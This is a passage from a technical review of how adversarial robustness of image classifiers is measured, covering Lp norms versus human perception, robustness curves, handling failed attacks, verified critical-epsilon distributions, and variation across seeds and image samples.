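The idea that the search determines much of a perturbation's shape predates the capped-L1 study. In 2023, Liang's team attacked 500 ImageNet images with different combinations of norm, loss and optimiser, and measured L1 divided by L2, which is the square root of effective support. Changing any of the three changed the distribution of this ratio. A general-purpose optimiser produced a wider range of sparsity than Auto-PGD with the same norm and loss.

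They attribute this to experimenters usually setting budgets well above the distance to the boundary. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, a typical budget was 12, while most of the distances they estimated for 88 images were much smaller. The permitted region then contains infinitely many perturbations that cause an error, some sparse and some dense, and the loss and the optimiser determine which one the attack finds. They suspect that adversarial training on a single attack teaches a model to resist only the patterns that attack produces. As evidence, they report that an L1 attack reduced accuracy to zero for two models trained on other distances. But the attack's budget of 1,200 is enough to change every value in a 224 × 224 image by two steps, so the failure may be due to the size of the perturbation as well as its pattern.

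Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, looked at where in the image the change falls. They compared three L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, all with a limit of 1:

- The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the true gradient, mostly changed the object itself. In a picture of a horse, 96% of the perturbation lay inside a box around the animal.
- ZOO has nearly the same objective but estimates the gradient from the model's scores and updates a few values at a time. It left scattered bright pixels, with 69% of the perturbation inside the box.
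- The Boundary attack sees only labels and takes a random walk from an image that the model already misclassifies. Its changes were fainter and spread across the picture, with 80% inside the box.

To find the cause, Wang's team altered one part of the Carlini–Wagner attack at a time. Replacing the true gradient with an estimate made the perturbation larger and less focused on the object, and starting from random noise instead of the original image added changes in the background. A classifier trained to recognise the three versions was right 96% of the time. Another distinguished ZOO from the Carlini–Wagner attack with estimated gradients 98% of the time, although the two differ mainly in whether they update a few values or all of them at each step. The classifiers may have used the size of the perturbations as well as their pattern, since the attacks had the same size limit but did not all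 reach it.

L-infinity attacks have recognisable patterns too. When both attacks were limited to a largest change of 0.03, PGD's changes clustered at a few sizes, with many at the limit itself, because it moves in fixed steps. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack without a fixed step size, produced a smooth, bell-shaped distribution with far fewer changes near the limit.

Summary numbers capture much less of this. Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks with many settings, producing 22,200 adversarial CIFAR-10 images for each of two networks. They tried to group the attacks using the four norms and eight measures of image quality for every image. PGD ended up near its close relatives, and HopSkipJump near the Boundary attack, but most of the other attacks formed no stable groups. The team concluded that it would be unsafe to test a defence against only one representative of each group. Wang's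 classifiers did better, possibly because they had the whole image, including the position of every change. Effective support, like the norms, doesn't depend on where the changes are, so it is 48 for a compact patch and also for 48 equal changes scattered across the picture.

### Norms and human perception

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Their argument applies to the many papers that treat a small norm as a sign that people will not notice the perturbation.

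A perturbation can have large norms and still leave an image looking much the same, because a slight rotation or shift can change nearly every pixel value. In two examples with CIFAR-sized images, the transformed picture looked much like the original, yet L0 was at least 3,010 out of 3,072, L2 at least 15.8 and L-infinity at least 0.87.

To show that closeness is not sufficient, Sharif's team asked 399 people to label images. One group saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network.

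| Norm and distance | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples | Accuracy on images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 study, a researcher edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels. The edits show that a perturbation with a small L0 norm can change what an image means, which is unsurprising because a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another.

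The CIFAR-10 distances are large by current standards. An L2 norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 steps per value, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 steps, three times the common budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Their experiment shows that these limits do not guarantee similarity, but it does not show whether tighter ones would.

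Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, avoided choosing a limit by having participants increase a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference from the original. If a norm measured visibility, perturbations of the same picture would become visible at the same value of that norm, whatever their shape. The analysis used three photographs and 42 participants, after the team excluded 26 others who failed attention checks.

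None of the usual norms gave a consistent threshold for when people notice a change to an image. In a picture of a panda, people noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at a median L1 norm of 8,928 on the 0–255 scale, but noticed a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method only at a median of 1,068,581, about 120 times as much. In a picture of a cat, they noticed a small rectangle at a median L-infinity norm of 35 and a large one at 12.

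The team also changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. If all 288 change by the same amount, both versions have the same norm for any p. But people noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and those around the eyes at 37. No p-norm, or any other formula that ignores position, can account for this difference. Among the measures the team tested, p = 3 came closest to human judgements, although it also failed to match them.

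Newer work often adds LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network represents two images internally. Shirian and colleagues found that their caps lowered the median LPIPS of successful attacks on an ImageNet model by 26% to 68%, depending on the attack. This suggests that images with more even perturbations look closer to the originals, but the team did not check this with human viewers.

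LPIPS also varies widely at a single budget. In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the mean LPIPS at 8/255 is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean of 0.067 at the same budget. A harmless two-pixel crop and resize gave slightly more, 0.074, and saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006.

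Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how altered their images look to people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten participants 40 images from four attacks, all limited to 16 steps, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because all 40 images were adversarial and everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. In a separate test that included unaltered images, participants identified 42% of the images from one of the less visible attacks.

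### Norms as a yardstick

Norms are useful even if they do not match human vision, because two laboratories that measure the same pair of images on the same pixel scale get the same L2 norm without recruiting participants or agreeing on a neural network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends norm limits by arguing that a precise definition of what an attacker may do lets researchers compute robustness, at least in principle. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Goodfellow and his co-authors intended norm-limited examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The paper objects to later work that presented this toy problem as a realistic security threat.

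*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, calls resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) agrees, and adds that norm limits make quantitative comparison possible. It says jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, have no comparable limit, which makes it hard to compare attacks or defences.

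"Necessary" means something different here than in Sharif's argument. Sharif and colleagues say that closeness in a norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike, while *RobustBench* says that keeping the same answer under small perturbations is necessary for a model to be robust. Both claims can be true, but the second holds only while the budget is too small to change what the image shows. If 35 edited pixels turn a 3 into an 8, a model that still answers 3 is wrong.

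The alternatives have flaws too. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, was only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. Sen's team also rejected SSIM, along with a distance based on a neural network.

A consistent unit of distance matters more than visibility for measuring how far an attack had to move an image. Reporting all four norms keeps that unit and lets readers calculate effective support, but they need the perturbation itself to see where the image changed.

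## From single norms to a distribution

A minimum-norm attack on a thousand images returns a thousand norms. For any budget ε, we can count the norms that are no larger than ε and divide by the number of images. The result, F(ε), is the cumulative distribution of the norms. It is also the share of images on which the attack can cause an error within the budget, so subtracting it from one gives the robustness curve:

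ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε) = share of inputs with dᵢ > ε

Here dᵢ is the smallest norm the attack found for input i. The curve steps down at each dᵢ. With a thousand images, each image lowers the curve by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard error from sampling is about 1.6 points where the curve is near 50%. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve as the share of errors, which is F and rises where ρ falls.

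Each dᵢ is an upper bound on the true distance, so the curve from an attack can't lie below the true curve, and a better search can only lower it. The critical epsilons from a verifier give a second curve, which can't lie above the true one. *RobustBench* uses only attacks, because proved lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that weren't trained to make such proofs easier.

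A fixed-budget attack can also supply the norms, but it needs several runs per image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a binary search, which lowers the budget after a success, raises it after a failure, and halves the remaining range each time. Ten runs narrow a range of 0.1 to about 0.0001. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one. Even so, when Cinà and colleagues added a budget search to Auto-PGD, it ranked first among the L1 attacks on ImageNet, although it took three times as long as the runner-up.

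### Two models with the same mean

Take two models that classify the same ten inputs correctly, and suppose that the attack finds the minimal perturbation every time. The sorted norms are:

- Model A: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8
- Model B: 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2

Both lists add up to 5, so the mean is 0.5 for both models. The median is also 0.5 for both, but their robustness curves are quite different.

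| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.35 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.45 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 20% |

The curves cross at 0.5. Model A is the safer choice against an attacker who can make only small changes, since all its inputs withstand a budget of 0.15. Model B has three inputs that fail under very small perturbations and a few that require larger perturbations than any of A's.

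### Inputs the model already gets wrong

If a model misclassifies an input before any attack, the norm for that input is zero because no change is needed. The robustness curve therefore starts at the model's ordinary accuracy instead of at 100%. Göpfert's team also define a margin curve, which ignores the correct label and measures how far each input is from the nearest point where the model's answer changes, so a misclassified input can also have a large distance.

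Leaving these inputs out can make a worse model look better. Suppose model B misclassified its three weakest inputs from the start, so their norms were 0 instead of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. The mean over all ten inputs would fall from 0.5 to 0.48, but the mean over correctly classified inputs would rise to 0.69 because it excludes the model's three weakest inputs.

Papers differ on whether an adversarial example has to start from a correctly classified input, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) calculate accuracy over all inputs, but the success rate of an untargeted attack only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of 87.3% without an attack and 48.3% under an attack with a budget of 8/255, so the attack's success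 rate was about 45% by their definition. Cinà's team define the success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which would make it 51.7%.

### When the attack fails

Suppose the attack on the original model B searches only up to a norm of 0.8. It finds no error for the two hardest inputs, whose true norms are 0.9 and 1.2. The mean norm over the eight successes is 0.36, compared with 0.5 over all ten inputs. The weaker attack makes the model look less robust because its failures remove the largest norms from the average.

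A weaker attack can also raise the mean norm by finding larger perturbations on the inputs where it succeeds. This can cancel the decrease from leaving out the inputs where it fails. If the weak attack's eight norms were each 38% too large, their mean would be 0.5, the same as a perfect attack's mean on all ten inputs.

An attack can fail on most images even when there is no limit on the norm. Cinà's team tested attacks this way, with 2,000 queries per image, and the Foolbox library's BB attack found an adversarial L1 perturbation for only 38% of CIFAR-10 images. A mean norm over those successes would leave out the other 62% of images.

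*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats such failures as a sign that the experimenter applied the attack incorrectly, because an attack with no limit could replace the picture with one from another class. Under the L-infinity norm, changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, to which the model gives a single answer. With ten equally common classes, that answer is wrong for 90% of images, so at least 90% must have a minimal L-infinity norm of 0.5 or less. If an attack that searched up to 0.5 failed on 30% of the images, it missed errors on at least 20%.

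The simplest precaution is to report the success rate with the norms. Readers who see "mean 0.36, success rate 80%" at least know that the mean covers only part of the data. The search limit should be included too, since an attack that stops at 0.8 and one that stops at 2 may have different success rates for that reason alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests setting a common threshold and counting any larger norm as a failure.

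A better approach is to keep the failures in the data as norms of unknown size above 0.8. Statisticians call such values censored. Model B's robustness curve is then the same as before up to 0.8, where it stands at 20%, and unknown beyond that. We can also still compute quantiles over all ten inputs, as long as they fall within the searched range. The median is still 0.5, because the two missing norms belong in the upper half whatever their exact size.

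In medical censoring, a patient who is alive at the end of a five-year study has survived for at least five years, but a failed attack doesn't set a similar lower bound on the true distance. The censored value is the norm this attack would need, and the true distance may be smaller.

Censoring is harder to handle if the norm at which the attack stops without finding an error varies between inputs. Suppose it finds errors at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three inputs and finds none for a fourth after searching up to 0.3. At a budget of 0.5, the robustness curve could be at 25% or 50%, depending on the fourth input. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for survival data, takes each norm where an error was found, calculates the share of inputs still under observation that survive it, and multiplies these shares. Up to 0.5, this gives ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. But the method assumes that where the search stops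 is unrelated to how hard the input is to attack, which is unlikely, so it is safer to report the range from 25% to 50%.

We can also compare two attacks on only the inputs that both solved. Suppose one attack finds all ten of B's minimal norms, while a second returns norms 10% larger on eight inputs and fails on the two hardest. The means over each attack's own successes are 0.5 and 0.40, so the second attack looks better. On the eight shared inputs the means are 0.36 and 0.40, which correctly ranks the first attack ahead.

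However, the shared inputs tend to be easier, so these means don't describe the whole dataset. Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped L1 attacks on images that the capped attack had solved. For the same reason, they treated the uncapped attack's success rate as a check on the comparison, not as a result for the whole dataset.

When an evaluation uses several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends keeping the best result for each input instead of choosing the attack with the best average. If one attack fails on only two inputs and another succeeds on those two, the combined results contain no failures.

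### Mean, median, quantiles and area

The table compares the usual summary statistics for models A and B. The last two columns both describe the attack that fails on B's two hardest inputs. One leaves the failures out, and the other counts them as norms above 0.8.

| Statistic | A | B, no failures | B, successes only | B, failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | At least 0.45 |
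| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20% quantile | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interquartile range | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Unknown |
| Area under the curve up to 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The 20% quantile is the smallest norm at which at least 20% of the inputs have failed. It shows the clearest difference between the models, a factor of six, and it matters most if an attacker can choose which input to attack. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, shows that B's norms are more spread out, but a large spread could come from inputs that fail at very small norms, inputs that fail only at very large ones, or both.

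The mean depends heavily on the largest norms, which are the ones most likely to be missing when an attack fails. In model B, one norm of 1.2 accounts for almost a quarter of the total. The median is more stable but describes only one point on the curve, the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is another point on that curve. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the adversarially trained model with 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) had a median norm of 0.030, just below that budget, as expected with accuracy just below 50%.

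The area under the whole curve is just the mean norm, because each input adds a strip of height 1/n and width dᵢ. It is 0.5 for both A and B. If perturbations larger than a chosen budget don't matter, the area up to that budget is more informative. Up to 0.5, the area is 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B.

Measuring the area only up to a maximum budget also gives failures a definite value. Cinà's team stop at the budget where the attack frontier reaches zero. For model B, this would be 1.2 if the frontier contained its true norms. Each input on which an attack fails then adds a strip 1.2 wide. With two failures, the area rises from 0.5 to 0.53, so the weaker attack gets a worse result, as it should. The mean over successes fell from 0.5 to 0.36, which made the weaker attack look better.

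They use these areas to calculate an optimality score, which is the area between an attack's curve and a horizontal line at the model's accuracy without an attack, divided by the corresponding area for the frontier. For the attack with two failures, the score is (1.2 − 0.53)/(1.2 − 0.5), or 96%.

In ImageNet tests for L0, the VFGA attack succeeded on only 63.6% of images but had an average score of 71.2%. Two other attacks succeeded on every image but scored only 53.6% and 39.2%, because their perturbations were much larger. When there is no limit on the norm, a high success rate alone therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

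Cinà's team warn that areas are not directly comparable between models whose accuracy without an attack differs, since a less accurate model can make up the difference with larger distances on the inputs it gets right. Scionis and colleagues add that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger at small budgets or large ones, which is the only difference between A and B.

### The case for whole curves

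*Wild Patterns* (2017) recommended testing machine learning systems against attacks of increasing strength and plotting how their performance falls. It called the plot a security evaluation curve and applied it to poisoned training data as well as to altered inputs.

In February 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended plotting success rate against perturbation budget, mainly as a check on the attack. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and the plot should extend until every attack succeeds. The paper accepted the mean or median distance as a single-number summary.

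Göpfert's team focused more on what a single budget leaves out about the model. They called the choice of budget and norm somewhat arbitrary and examined how the curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, switching between L1, L2 and L-infinity only stretches or compresses the curve, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. When the decision boundary is curved, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, every point is at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the L2 curve changes in a single jump, while the L1 and L-infinity curves change in several steps.

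Dong's team compared 16 models, eight of them for CIFAR-10, and found that which of two models was more robust could depend on the perturbation budget. Their main example was Mądry's adversarial training and a variant called TRADES.

| Measure on CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Mądry's method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| Median norm | 0.030 | 0.037 |
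| More accurate at a budget of 0.05 | | ✓ |
| More accurate at a budget of 0.15 | ✓ | |

The figures for 8/255 and the median come from an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. TRADES does better on both, but the curves cross at least twice, which can't be seen from either figure. The first crossing matters for ordinary use because it reflects a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. The second matters less because a budget of 0.15 lets each pixel value change by up to 38 steps, almost five times the usual limit.

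They also plotted accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed budget. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100, the second is harder for that attack to break, a difference the robustness curve doesn't show.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found a clearer reversal within the usual range of budgets when they compared four robust training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training was the best of the four at a budget of 1/255, with a robust accuracy of 62%, and the worst at 8/255, with 8%. A method that trains on a proved upper bound on the loss rose from third place, with 57%, to first, with 27%. The methods trained the networks to resist different perturbations, which may explain part of the reversal. Scionis and colleagues (2026)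 found that rankings of newer models also change with the budget.

Risse's team examined 22 robustness papers from three major conferences. Twelve reported results at only one budget, five used a few budgets, and five covered the range extensively. Using a few budgets may not be enough. The team proved that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

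A single budget also gives developers a target to train for. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models trained with a budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar collection of clothing images, changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just far enough to pass the test at that budget. Reporting the full curve doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see the change in slope.

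Even a full curve applies to only one norm. Suppose the norms in the ten-input example are L-infinity distances, and A and B are linear classifiers of four pixel values, with weights 2, 2, 2, 2 for A and 4, 2, 1, 1 for B. By the formula for linear classifiers, A's L1 distances are four times its L-infinity distances, while B's are twice as large. A's L1 norms therefore run from 0.8 to 3.2 and B's from 0.1 to 2.4, and A is at least as robust as B at every L1 budget. Risse's team prove more generally that two curves can cross in one norm but not in another, even for linear classifiers.

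There is still a good argument for a fixed budget, because perturbations further along the curve may change what the picture shows. *RobustBench* uses limits such as 8/255 to avoid this. Risse's team agree that we need a way to decide which perturbations count as small, particularly when curves cross. If the largest harmless budget in the ten-input example is 0.4, A is the better model and the crossing at 0.5 doesn't matter. If it is 0.8, the choice depends on how often we expect attacks of each size.

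## What measured distributions look like

Models A and B in the previous section are made up. Bosman and colleagues measured real distributions of the critical epsilon, the largest radius within which an image provably keeps its correct label, for 12 networks that classify MNIST digits. Because these figures come from a verifier, a large value can't be the result of a poor attack.

### Twelve networks and two hundred images

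The 12 networks are standard test cases in verification research and were trained normally, without attacks. Their test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, the team took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those the network misclassified, which left 2,301 combinations of image and network. They measured perturbations in the L-infinity norm.

For each combination, a binary search covered 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. The program ran the verifier on two radii at once and cancelled one run if the other made it unnecessary. If the larger radius was safe, the smaller one had to be safe too, and if the smaller radius contained an error, so did the larger one. On average, the search took about 12 verifier runs and 3.5 hours of processor time.

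The team recorded the largest radius that the verifier proved safe below the first error. An image that is safe at 0.003 but has an error at 0.005 is recorded as 0.003. In 2.6% of cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory between the two radii, so the recorded value may be well below the true one.

Two of the networks, net and relu_4_1024, swap ranks between a radius of 0.012, which many other papers use, and one of 0.04. The figures are for the training images that each network classified correctly.

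| Measure | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Smallest critical epsilon | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Mean critical epsilon | 0.042 | 0.073 |

Relu_4_1024 has the highest median of the 12 networks, but 7% of its images fail at a radius where the network named "net" has no failures. Bosman's team found no clear relationship between a network's median and its minimum.

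### How far to trust the log-normal shape

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so the values themselves have a long tail on the high side. The team compared each measured distribution with a log-normal one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. At the usual 5% level, the test rejected the log-normal shape for only one of the 12 networks. The team suggests that researchers could use this result to estimate a network's robustness without verifying large numbers of images.

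But with about 100 images, the standard test rejects a shape only if its curve is about 14 percentage points from the measured one somewhere. It rejects even less often if the log-normal curve was fitted to the same images. Other shapes would pass too. For example, the network net_256x6 has a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035 on the training images. A gamma distribution, another common skewed shape, with the same mean and standard deviation stays within 4 percentage points of the log-normal curve everywhere.

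The log-normal and gamma curves differ much more in their predictions for the most fragile images. At a radius of 0.014, the log-normal curve predicts that fewer than 0.1% of images fail, while the gamma curve predicts nearly 1%. The weakest training image for net_256x6 had a critical epsilon of just 0.001. A log-normal distribution with this network's mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one image in a billion below 0.003. Unless a time-out lowered the 0.001 value, the log-normal curve fits the fragile end of the distribution poorly.

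When the team repeated the test for five networks with 400 other training images, it rejected the log-normal shape. They say this is because the test is too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. But for a typical network in the study, one grid step contains at most about 3% of the images, which is below the test's threshold of about 7 percentage points for 400 images. The larger sample may have revealed a real departure from the log-normal shape.

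The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly for any network, but only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more between the curves would have been significant. The mean norm was slightly lower on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two. All the networks were tested on the same images, so those test images may just have been a little harder. Any difference is probably small in the middle of the distribution, but 100 images are too few to show whether the most fragile inputs are equally common in both sets.

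### Adversarial training and larger networks

Bosman's team then retrained two of the MNIST designs on images attacked with either the fast gradient sign method (one step) or PGD (many steps).

| Network and training | Mean, training images | Mean, test images | Smallest, training images | Smallest, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024, ordinary | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024, one-step | 0.244 | 0.223 | 0.077 | 0.017 |
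| relu_4_1024, PGD | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| nn, ordinary | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| nn, one-step | 0.188 | 0.174 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| nn, PGD | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

PGD training raised the mean critical epsilon by a factor of 4 for relu_4_1024 and 9 or 10 for nn, but the lowest critical epsilon on a test image was still only 0.007, less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. The means exclude misclassified images, and relu_4_1024 had more of these after PGD training, when its test accuracy fell from 94% to 78%. Counting them as zeros would lower its mean on the test images from 0.290 to about 0.22, still more than three times the value before PGD training.

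The log-normal shape mostly disappeared in these four retrained networks, where the test rejected it in seven of eight cases, counting training and test images separately. The results for larger networks were mixed. Two adversarially trained networks for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, passed on both sets of images, although the same design with ordinary training failed on both. Four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also passed on both, but each of those tests used 25 images or fewer and so had little power to reject the log-normal shape.

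The gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest at which the verifier found an error was also wider for larger networks. For one traffic-sign network, the average proved radius was 0.007 with ordinary training and 0.015 with PGD training. The average gaps were 0.010 and 0.029, so the true mean could lie between 0.007 and 0.017 with ordinary training and between 0.015 and 0.044 with PGD training. These ranges overlap, so the measurements don't prove that PGD training raised the mean. For some CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier solved nothing for about half of the images or more, so a histogram of their critical epsilons partly reflects the verifier's limits.

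### Norms from an attack compared with random noise

For networks that verifiers cannot handle, the measured distributions come from attacks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) recorded the smallest successful perturbation along the direction chosen by their gradient attack. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each successfully attacked image, with L2 norms up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the smallest successful perturbation. They split the smaller datasets into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a network for each. The table gives the median results on test images for these problems, and the results for a single network on ImageNet.

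| Images | Attack succeeded | Noise succeeded, up to 2 times the norm | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.5% |

Noise counts as successful if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label. The percentages cover only images on which the attack had worked, so for the clothing images, the distribution of norms describes just over half of the data.

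Sutton's team also prove how rarely noise should succeed if the boundary near an image is flat. If the boundary is at a distance ε and the noise is spread evenly over a ball of radius r in n dimensions, the chance that one random perturbation crosses it is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

If the boundary is flat and ε is the true distance to it, each attempt on a CIFAR-10 image with r = 10ε has about a one in ten million chance of success, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. They succeeded on 41%, so either the boundary bends towards the images or the attack's norms were well above the true distances. With a flat boundary, a 41% success rate would require a typical distance of about 0.6 times the norm the attack found. The networks do resist noise, but the comparison suggests that this attack overestimated many images' distance from the boundary.

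### How much networks agree about difficult images

How hard an image is to attack depends only partly on the image, since different networks rank the same images in different orders from fragile to robust. Bosman's team compared these rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the average correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

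If each network's ranking combines a part common to all networks with an independent part of its own, the correlation between two networks' rankings is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. In this simple model, the image accounts for about 55% of the variance in rank among training images and 39% among test images, and the rest depends on the network.

The correlations between pairs of networks varied widely on training images, from 0.82 for two networks with six layers each to 0.18 for net and relu_4_1024, the pair that changed places between 0.012 and 0.04. On test images, that pair's correlation was only 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with fewer than 100 images. Networks with similar designs tended to have higher correlations, although the team cautions that all the networks had similar training.

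The lower agreement on test images suggests that training gives different networks a similar ranking of the training images by fragility, and that this agreement only partly carries over to new images. Even when the same image was fragile for two networks, the nearest error could be a different class for each.

### The same network with a different random seed

Two networks with the same design and training data can also differ. A number called the seed determines the random weights a network starts with and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran a verifier on the first 100 test images.

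| L-infinity radius | Mean share of images proved safe | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

At one radius, accuracy under attack differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Accuracy without an attack had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points across seeds, so measuring it would not have revealed this gap.

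The variation looks less extreme when we measure it as a distance. The average share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius. If changing the seed mainly shifts the robustness curve sideways, a shift of about 0.001 (a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale) could produce this standard deviation. Two seeds can therefore have similar median distances but very different robust accuracy at a radius where the curve is steep.

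The verifier also had only five minutes per image and radius, so a seed with a low score may have many nearby errors or may just be harder to verify. The paper reports only the share proved safe, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the seeds' scores on each. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so a seed that did well on one half almost always did well on the other. This points to a shift of the whole distribution. When they repeated the experiment with small pictures of the Martian surface, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on the radius. At most radii, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 6 points, or three images out of 50, so chance could easily reorder the seeds.

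They also compared these standard deviations with the improvements that 11 papers on certified robustness had reported without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the maximum standard deviation in either experiment (28.9 and 11.8). This is a good reason to report results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance, because those papers used other networks, training methods and radii.

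### The choice of images

Researchers who attack ImageNet networks usually pick a sample of about 1,000 images, and Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They started with the 19,025 validation images that seven different networks all classified correctly. They attacked each network in turn and recorded the smallest perturbation that also fooled one of the others. These norms are usually larger than those needed to fool only the attacked network, because the perturbation must also fool a network the attack didn't use.

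Some images were consistently easier to attack. With seven networks, a perturbation can be transferred from one to another in 42 ways. On average over the three attacks, the perturbations for 1,743 images succeeded in more than 25 of these transfers, and those for 585 images succeeded in fewer than 5. For 9,615 images, about half of the total, at least one network changed its label after random noise or a change in contrast that altered no pixel value by more than 38 steps. The images whose perturbations transferred most often also tended to need smaller perturbations.

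The team then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images. Across these samples, the share of successful transfers differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average L2 norm by up to 1.01 and the average L-infinity norm by up to 0.03. The range across 10,000 draws normally spans almost eight standard errors, so the standard error of the transfer rate is about 1.6 points, no more than the usual sampling error for 1,000 images. Two random samples will rarely differ by nearly 12.5 points.

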